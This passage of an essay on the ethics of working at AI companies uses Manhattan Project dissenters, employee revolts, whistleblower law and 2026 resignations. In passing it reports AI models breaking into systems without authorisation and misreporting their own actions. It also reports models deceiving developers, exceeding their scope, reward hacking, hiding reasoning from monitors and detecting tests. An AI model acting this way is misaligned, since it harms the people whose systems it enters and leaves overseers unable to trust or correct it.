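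Walzer did not think anguish was enough. He distrusted the "suffering servant", who does terrible things with a heavy heart and decides for himself how much he ought to suffer. He suspected such people of masochism or hypocrisy, though he admitted that this was often unfair. Newport's anger at researchers who warn of the danger and keep building AI has a similar source. Walzer preferred the attitude of the Russian terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill and then accept execution. He compared it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment.

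Walzer recognised that nobody punishes politicians for dirty hands. AI developers are in much the same position, and many are paid very well. Those who stay could still accept penalties set by other people, for example by supporting laws that would make their own company liable for the harm it does. A person who calls the work a necessary wrong but opposes every penalty for it is hard to take seriously.

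The idea of dirty hands also suits elected politicians better than engineers because candidates make a commitment to their supporters, and the office brings a duty to protect people. Walzer thought that everyone else probably has a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. No voter asked an AI company's staff to take such positions, so they can't claim that their office required them to do terrible things.

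### Leaving the atomic bomb project

Physicists faced a similar choice in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Joseph Rotblat joined because of a race argument with only one rival, Germany. He feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he wanted the Allies to have one as a deterrent.

Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat stayed for several more months. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had been unhappy about the work but could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave.

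Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he later asked why they stayed. They most often cited scientific curiosity, wanting to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

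Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He could easily refute it, but the intelligence chief insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice, and his colleagues could learn nothing from it.

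Rotblat then moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how his work was used. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the nuclear threat. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and notes that he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Scientists did not have to leave the project early to do this later work, since Rotblat met former Manhattan Project colleagues at Pugwash.

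The story rests largely on Rotblat's own memories, which he published forty years later. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of this account. Rotblat didn't present himself as a model, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

### Staying to petition

At the project's laboratory in Chicago, other scientists stayed and objected to how the government meant to use the bomb. On 11 June 1945 Franck, Hughes and colleagues completed *The Franck Report*, named after the physicist James Franck, who chaired their committee. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that dropping the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place would inevitably start an arms race, and they called for international control of atomic power. They asked the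 government to treat the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005).

Franck took the report to Washington the next day for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. The committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it against Japan. Four leading physicists on its scientific panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then rejected a demonstration. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recognised an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives.

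Leo Szilard, who sat on Franck's committee, had more reason than most to feel responsible. In 1939 he had written the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the US government to begin work on the bomb. He now organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), in which he and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities first. They did not ask him to rule out the bomb or end the project.

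Szilard doubted that his petition would work. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he asked colleagues to sign "however small the chance" of influencing events. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked their lives, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. Szilard was making Kutz's point about people who keep silent, half a century before Kutz.

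The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to the petition and its signers. Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the military stopped it as a security risk. Groves held the petition until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry after the war, either because they could not get security clearance or because they still objected to the work.

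Rotblat's departure and the petition had no effect on the bombing of Hiroshima, but theories of complicity distinguish between them. Kutz's principle implies that the signers were still among those who could say "we built it", while Rotblat had withdrawn once the project no longer served the purpose for which he joined. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a petition is evidence that the signers don't share the project's purpose, but it doesn't change their contribution. A signer who kept working deserved less blame than an enthusiastic colleague and more than someone who stopped. The same would apply to AI researchers who sign letters asking for a slowdown and then return to capabilities work.

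The comparison with AI fails in important ways. The petitioners could support building the bomb as a deterrent and oppose dropping it, because a president had to make a separate decision to use it. With loss of control, there may be no such decision. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the most capable of them. The comparison is closer for military contracts, where a government chooses how to use a finished model.

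Rotblat also had only one rival to consider, and he learned that it had dropped out. AI companies have several rivals, none of which has stopped, so an employee waiting for similar news may never get it. The physicists also knew they were making a weapon, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their work will kill anyone, and most people use AI for peaceful purposes. That uncertainty lowers the responsibility of an engineer who has looked at the evidence and honestly thinks the danger is remote, but it lowers it much less for one who puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

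Secrecy made the biggest practical difference. Groves could keep a petition from the president, and an intelligence officer could make Rotblat lie about why he was leaving. Coxon spoke publicly, so the lack of response to the scientists in 1945 is poor evidence of what dissent at an AI company can achieve.

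## Pressing for safety from inside a company

The physicists who signed Szilard's petition had nowhere else to do that kind of work, but a researcher who falls out with OpenAI can join a rival within weeks and post an objection online in a minute. According to Hirschman's theory, managers should listen to someone who can leave and object publicly so easily. It is hard to tell whether such people have made AI companies more careful, because a company that slows down usually has several reasons.

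### How staff can influence a company

Safety staff influence a company most directly through its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models that cross set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Employees design the tests, run them and report the results. On 7 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without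 a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the model two days later. The tests had delayed it by a few weeks and improved its safeguards, but the testers could not veto the release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of senior safety staff makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

Leaders can also eliminate the positions from which staff exert influence. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* relayed a report that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team. The team's job was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits everyone. OpenAI had disbanded another team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, in 2024.

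Employees can also try to persuade the company's leaders, which is fairly easy to attempt in a company of a few thousand people, but the leaders may already be worried. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). If Marks is right, another memo about the danger will change little, because competition keeps the companies building. Staff would need enough bargaining power to make the company lose more by carrying on.

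### Why AI workers have bargaining power

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) gives the standard account of where that power comes from. Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and technology workers and explained their successes in two ways.

One source of AI researchers' influence is that they form an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what should be done. Officials and executives rely on such people most when an issue is new, technical and uncertain. Nuclear scientists and strategists had this kind of influence on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

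The other explanation is bargaining power, which is the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement, and to withstand the harm to oneself. Belfield thought most conditions favoured AI workers. Their employers depended on highly skilled people, who were in short supply and hard to replace. Large technology companies also sold mainly to consumers, who notice scandals. AI workers seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. AI workers' main weaknesses were that few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

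In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The protest helped end Google's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle disputes in private arbitration. Earlier that year, staff had opposed a military contract. Yet two Google employees complained at the time that it was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to have to organise against one dubious project after another.

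A change to arbitration rules costs a company far less than delaying its main product. Managers have a financial reason to give way when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that staff will leave, *L* is what their leaving would cost, and *C* is the cost of giving way. Suppose thirty specialists demand a three-month delay that would cost $2 billion, and losing them would cost $3 billion. Their threat should work if managers think they are more than two-thirds likely to carry it out. If the signatories of a letter don't intend to leave, *p* is about zero, so the letter has to work by persuasion or embarrassment.

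Several of these conditions have changed since 2020. Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists and warned that this could weaken workers if demand did not keep up. At the top of the profession, demand grew faster than supply, and in 2025 Meta offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. But AI agents now do much of the work below that level. If agents could do half the work of the thirty specialists, losing them would cost $1.5 billion, and managers would rather let all thirty go than accept the delay. For now, automation may strengthen the position of the few people who direct the agents, since each is responsible for more of the company's output.

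The companies' customers have changed as well. Belfield contrasted Google, which needs the public to like it, with Palantir, a data company that relies on a few large clients. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which makes it less exposed to a consumer boycott than Google was. The community is also much larger than when most of its members met at the same few conferences, so they may find it harder to agree on a demand.

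### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

The most successful use of employee power at an AI company reversed a board decision. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity and none to investors.

Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

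Pressure from employees clearly caused this outcome. The board had shown no sign of changing its mind before they revolted, and it could hardly have run a company with no staff. Investors and Microsoft were also pressing for Altman's return, but much of their leverage came from the likelihood that employees would follow him.

The employees' threat to move to Microsoft would have been strong even against directors who cared only about safety, because the same people would have built much the same models there, outside the board's control. If the staff had resigned without going to Microsoft, OpenAI's work would have stopped, and a worried director might have accepted that. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission".

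The conflict between OpenAI's staff and its board over Altman's dismissal was not only about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so trust and safety were not entirely separate issues. The employees also had mixed motives. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and they were about to have a chance to sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion.

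The revolt therefore confirms Belfield's claim about employees' power, but it doesn't show that they will use it to make AI safer. Staff who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down would be demanding something that reduces the value of their own shares. No comparable majority at a frontier AI company has publicly made that threat.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. Willison later counted 1,324.

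The workers asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not threaten to stop work.

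Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter. Their signatures made it more persuasive to governments, which could no longer assume that the companies would resist. But we can learn little from it about employees' power over their managers, because some of the most important managers supported it too.

Ten days later OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, and on 18 August it paused some other work on its models. It gave the results of its hacking tests as the reason, and it had just learned what its models could do to another company. Anthropic's chief executive and many of its staff had signed the letter too, but *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted that month that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The difference between the companies is easier to explain by what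 each had found in its own models than by the letter, since employees of both had signed it.

The letter may have had a slower effect by making it respectable for executives to talk about pacing. In September, Altman and Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and in November Amodei urged federal pauses in training. But both men had been warning about AI for years, and Amodei had already endorsed the idea in July. Government action on the proposal would be better evidence of the letter's influence than more statements from its signatories.

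### Why OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October to run ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. In *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that it tended to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

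Employees certainly had a part in this decision, since they tested the model and Jain explained the decision, but no public evidence shows that they had to force it on anyone. Neither Stanciuc nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, mentions a petition, a threat to resign or a quarrel between safety staff and executives. Private objections may have mattered, since they leave few traces, but the decision can be explained without them. OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June and broken into Hugging Face in July. Another incident, involving a model that the company knew to be deceptive, would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to scrap the model, because a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product.

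The decision did hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits the company but thinks no private company should make such a choice, because its competitors have every incentive to exploit the delay. He also points out that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had problems. On the day OpenAI dropped Astra 6.1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

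OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model as Astra 6.1. The case is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a release when the people who apply it and the company's leaders agree, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

### Fear of the unreleased models

Two months later, some employees did disagree with their leaders, mostly anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

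They were worried partly about how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at obtaining them by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. They also worried that models were hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people who monitor them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, which seems to conflict with Marks's view that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps senior researchers are more worried than both their junior colleagues and the executives above them.

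Staff had similar concerns by March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". The companies released many stronger models over the next two and a half years, so widespread private worry can evidently coexist with rapid development.

The employees in the 2026 report had no common demand. One idea was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders only narrower products built with them. That would prevent some misuse but do little about loss of control, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Staff can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to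 release a model it called Model 2, yet its staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. In response to the employees, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Six days after the report appeared, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. Publication probably didn't cause it, because the company's spokesperson had already told Mills that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's training to allow for more security. The internal arguments Mills described and the results of Anthropic's own tests could have contributed. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases, but didn't say whether employees had asked for them.

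Of these cases, only the 2023 revolt clearly shows employees forcing a company to do something it would otherwise have refused. In the others, either staff and managers wanted similar things or outsiders can't tell who persuaded whom. Employees who stay to influence a company may well have some effect, but they shouldn't assume that every delay is proof of it.

### What employees may say

OpenAI changed its rules on employees' speech under pressure. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and forbade them to reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned), which could be most of what an early employee owned.

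The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, had refused to sign. Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some of which bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. There is little doubt that exposure caused the change, since the terms had been in place for years. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some agreements, and in July 2024 it promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

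On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
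- to let staff discuss risks in public so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried the signatories was legal. No frontier AI company accepted all four commitments the letter asked for. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October, but it already had a hotline for complaints when the letter appeared, so its system for raising concerns can be credited only partly to the letter.

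Legislators have since dealt with some of the problem. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets certain employees report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. The main protections in late 2026 are these:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
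| US securities law | Employees of listed companies, and anyone who reports to the securities regulator | Suspected fraud on investors and other breaches of securities law | The regulator and, for listed companies' staff, also Congress or a supervisor |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, with its AI Act | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

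SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But its protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties would usually have to rely on California's general law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover contractors or protect anyone for going to the press, and they would not have covered Coxon's post.

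Across the United States, the most useful protection comes from laws written for investors. These have applied more fully to Anthropic since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An employee who believes the company has misled shareholders about the dangers of its models could now report this as possible fraud. But these laws only indirectly protect employees whose main concern is public safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would directly cover dangers to public safety, even when no law has been broken.

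European law allows more public speech. Since August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A worker can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the worker has good reason to think a breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But most employees of frontier AI companies work in the United States or Britain, where they can't count on the directive's protection.

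### Should safety staff state their views publicly?

These laws protect some people who choose to speak, but critics argue that safety staff who stay have a duty to speak. According to Axios, Coxon wrote after resigning that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If that is right, the public hears a milder version of what the best-informed people believe.

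In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that if people who joined AI companies to make the technology safer think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of power, and would prefer a ban on AGI, they should say so openly. They think a general statement that AI carries catastrophic risks is not enough, because a politician may take it as a request for research money or as a reason to help the more careful company win. It is much harder to misread an employee who says, "I do this work only because others are doing it, and I would rather you stopped us all."

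Supporters of this view add that companies cite their safety research to justify continuing. A researcher who talks cheerfully about technical progress on a podcast without mentioning that they want the whole race to stop may leave listeners thinking that the experts have things under control. One former OpenAI employee recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while there, even when they didn't much mind whether they stayed or left. Supporters argue that because people watch what others dare to say, a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for the rest to speak out by doing so themselves.

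A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest reply. The researcher doubted that a ban was politically possible and thought a few more names would add little when Geoffrey Hinton was already warning the public. Public statements could also lead senior managers to see safety staff as troublemakers, and the staff could then lose the influence they had stayed for. Companies let employees speak to journalists expecting them to be careful, and someone who embarrasses the company will probably lose that permission. The researcher preferred blunt memos and arguments on internal channels, where colleagues would see them. A cautious press office is also little indication of whether a company's engineers will adopt a safer method.

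The researcher would have been surprised if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had been willing to ask governments to shut down every AI developer. More than 1,000 people signed the July 2026 letter, but that doesn't settle the argument, because its request was much weaker. Someone who thinks development should continue at full speed for another two years could sign a call for tools that would make it possible to slow development later.

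Many employees also sincerely disagree with a ban. Some expect a pause to do more good later, when there is better evidence of danger and AI can help with the research. Others think the benefits of AI justify continuing. A norm that every safety researcher must call for a halt would pressure these people to say things they don't believe, and the public would learn less from what any of them said.

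The critics are right that when the public bears a risk it hasn't agreed to, the people who understand that risk best should at least not give a false impression of it. A researcher who speaks publicly about safety should be willing to say how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would prefer everyone to stop. Someone with no public role has less of an obligation to seek one, particularly when the law would not protect them. An employer that punishes honest answers also weakens the case for staying, since managers who can't tolerate a researcher's opinion in public are unlikely to act on it in private when that would mean giving up a product launch.

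Hubinger's reply to Coxon came close to this standard. Two months later, Mills still referred to Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead, so people don't always lose their jobs for being candid. But Amodei was saying publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Hubinger had quoted him approvingly, so the reply took less courage than it would have at a company whose chief executive denied this.

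## What public resignations achieve

Hubinger was replying to a colleague who had just quit. A public resignation can affect an AI company in four ways, but people who argue about resigning often consider only one.

When someone resigns, the company loses their work until it finds a replacement, though the industry as a whole loses nothing if they join a rival. People who resign can also tell outsiders something they didn't know. Resigning can show that a warning is sincere, because someone who gives up money or a career to issue it probably means it. But it also reduces the person's influence, since a former employee no longer runs tests, attends meetings or sees unreleased models.

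Giving up shares to speak out is stronger evidence of sincerity when few insincere people would do the same. Suppose a listener thinks an employee is equally likely to sincerely fear AI or to just want attention. If one sincere employee in five would give up their shares to speak, but only one attention-seeker in fifty, the listener should be about 91% sure that someone who does it is sincere. If resigning can make a person famous, perhaps one attention-seeker in ten would do it, and the figure falls to 67%. Even a very large sacrifice is evidence only of what the person believes, not of whether the belief is correct.

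### What the people who left objected to

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the risks of AI without worrying how it would affect the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He had thought that general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. People who stayed also had some freedom to speak. Four weeks after Hinton left, he and Demis Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind, both signed the *Statement on AI Risk*.

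Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published.

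Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the next month over its priorities. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. Leike complained that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Before the end of May, he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

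Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published a letter to his team. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril", and "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, and that he hoped to study poetry. Gizmodo's mockery of the letter's vagueness was harsh, but Sharma didn't name a single decision by Anthropic that he thought was wrong. Fifteen days later the company dropped its requirement to pause, and readers could not have known from the letter whether he had that change in mind.

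Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days after Sharma because OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, not because of extinction risk. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* recounts that Hitzig argued in the New York Times that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor", and that OpenAI might follow the same path as Facebook. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected advertising income to give the company strong incentives to break its own rules.

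Tech Brew treated these departures as one trend, together with those of two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI who left that week with friendly farewells. Counting every resignation as a warning that AI may kill everyone exaggerates how many insiders have left for that reason. Hitzig could be right about advertising even if AI poses no risk of extinction, and so could Caitlin Kalinowski about OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she left the company over the deal in March.

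The effects differed as much as the motives. The judgements in this table are rough:

| Person | Labour withdrawn | Information released | Cost to the person | Influence given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Little, since he was 75 | None about Google | Low | Some |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | OpenAI's terms for departing staff | Very high | Some |
| Leike | None from the industry | His team's shortage of resources | Low, since a rival hired him | Considerable, if leaders still listened |
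| Sharma | Yes | Almost none | Unknown | Considerable |
| Hitzig | Yes, from OpenAI | Little, since the advertisements were public | Unknown | Unknown |

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent three years on pretraining research. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which CTV News reports he considered more cautious.

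In a series of posts on X, Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch from a private company's staff chat on Slack. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made this more likely. But he feared that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

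He also urged researchers at AI companies to imagine what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He did not explicitly tell them to quit.

In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. No single discovery made him leave, though OpenAI had just used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He feared that similar progress in AI research would lead to still faster progress. When TIME asked whether he regretted his work, he answered "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

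Before leaving, he talked to many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed about the risks. He thought they stayed out of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and believed the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, even if there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. They were applying the replaceability argument to themselves. Each may have been right that quitting alone would change little, but when everyone reasons this way, they never find out how many others would have left with them.

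Most researchers who have quit with prominent public warnings worked on safety, so their employers lost safety work. Coxon's resignation was unusual because he had been making models more powerful. Anthropic lost little of that work, since it had managed without him until that spring and could presumably do so again. Because he had been there so briefly, he also had little influence to give up.

He also revealed few new facts. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to later. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He described dealing with models that detect when someone is testing them as a daily part of the work.

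Coxon's most important disclosure was that senior people were more frightened than they sounded in public. Outsiders could not check this, but Hubinger and Marks supported him, and Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Hirschman described something similar in East Germany, where emigration prompted those who stayed to protest. But Coxon needed people still at the company to confirm what he said. If Hubinger, Marks and Benton had already resigned, Anthropic could have dismissed them all as former employees with a grievance.

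Coxon's resignation was fairly costly, which suggests that he was sincere. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so a cynic could argue that he might profit if talk of extinction helps sell AI, but he also called OpenAI irresponsible, which seems an unlikely way to raise the value of its shares. The publicity is a better reason for doubt. Gizmodo pointed out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before posting, and other interviews followed within days. A sincere person would also want the warning to reach as many people as possible, but fame still offsets part of what he gave up.

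Coxon may not have left mainly for the effect his departure would have. Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build self-improving systems. Williams would recognise that as a reason about a person's own actions, which would hold even if nobody had read the posts.

### How the warning spread

Forlini (2026) reports that Coxon's announcement had more than 90 million views within a day and over 150 million within two. Lichtenberg gives figures of 6.1 million for Leike's 2024 post and about one million for Sharma's letter. A view only means the post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it.

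Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg thought none of the earlier warnings had produced such a fast response from both parties.

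Coxon can take only part of the credit, because Sanders was already working on his bill. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence later in September, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

Lichtenberg also doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. More senior people had said much the same since 2023, but public opinion had changed. In 2026 many Americans turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In one survey Lichtenberg cites, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone already angry about a nearby data centre may be more willing to believe that the company behind it is reckless.

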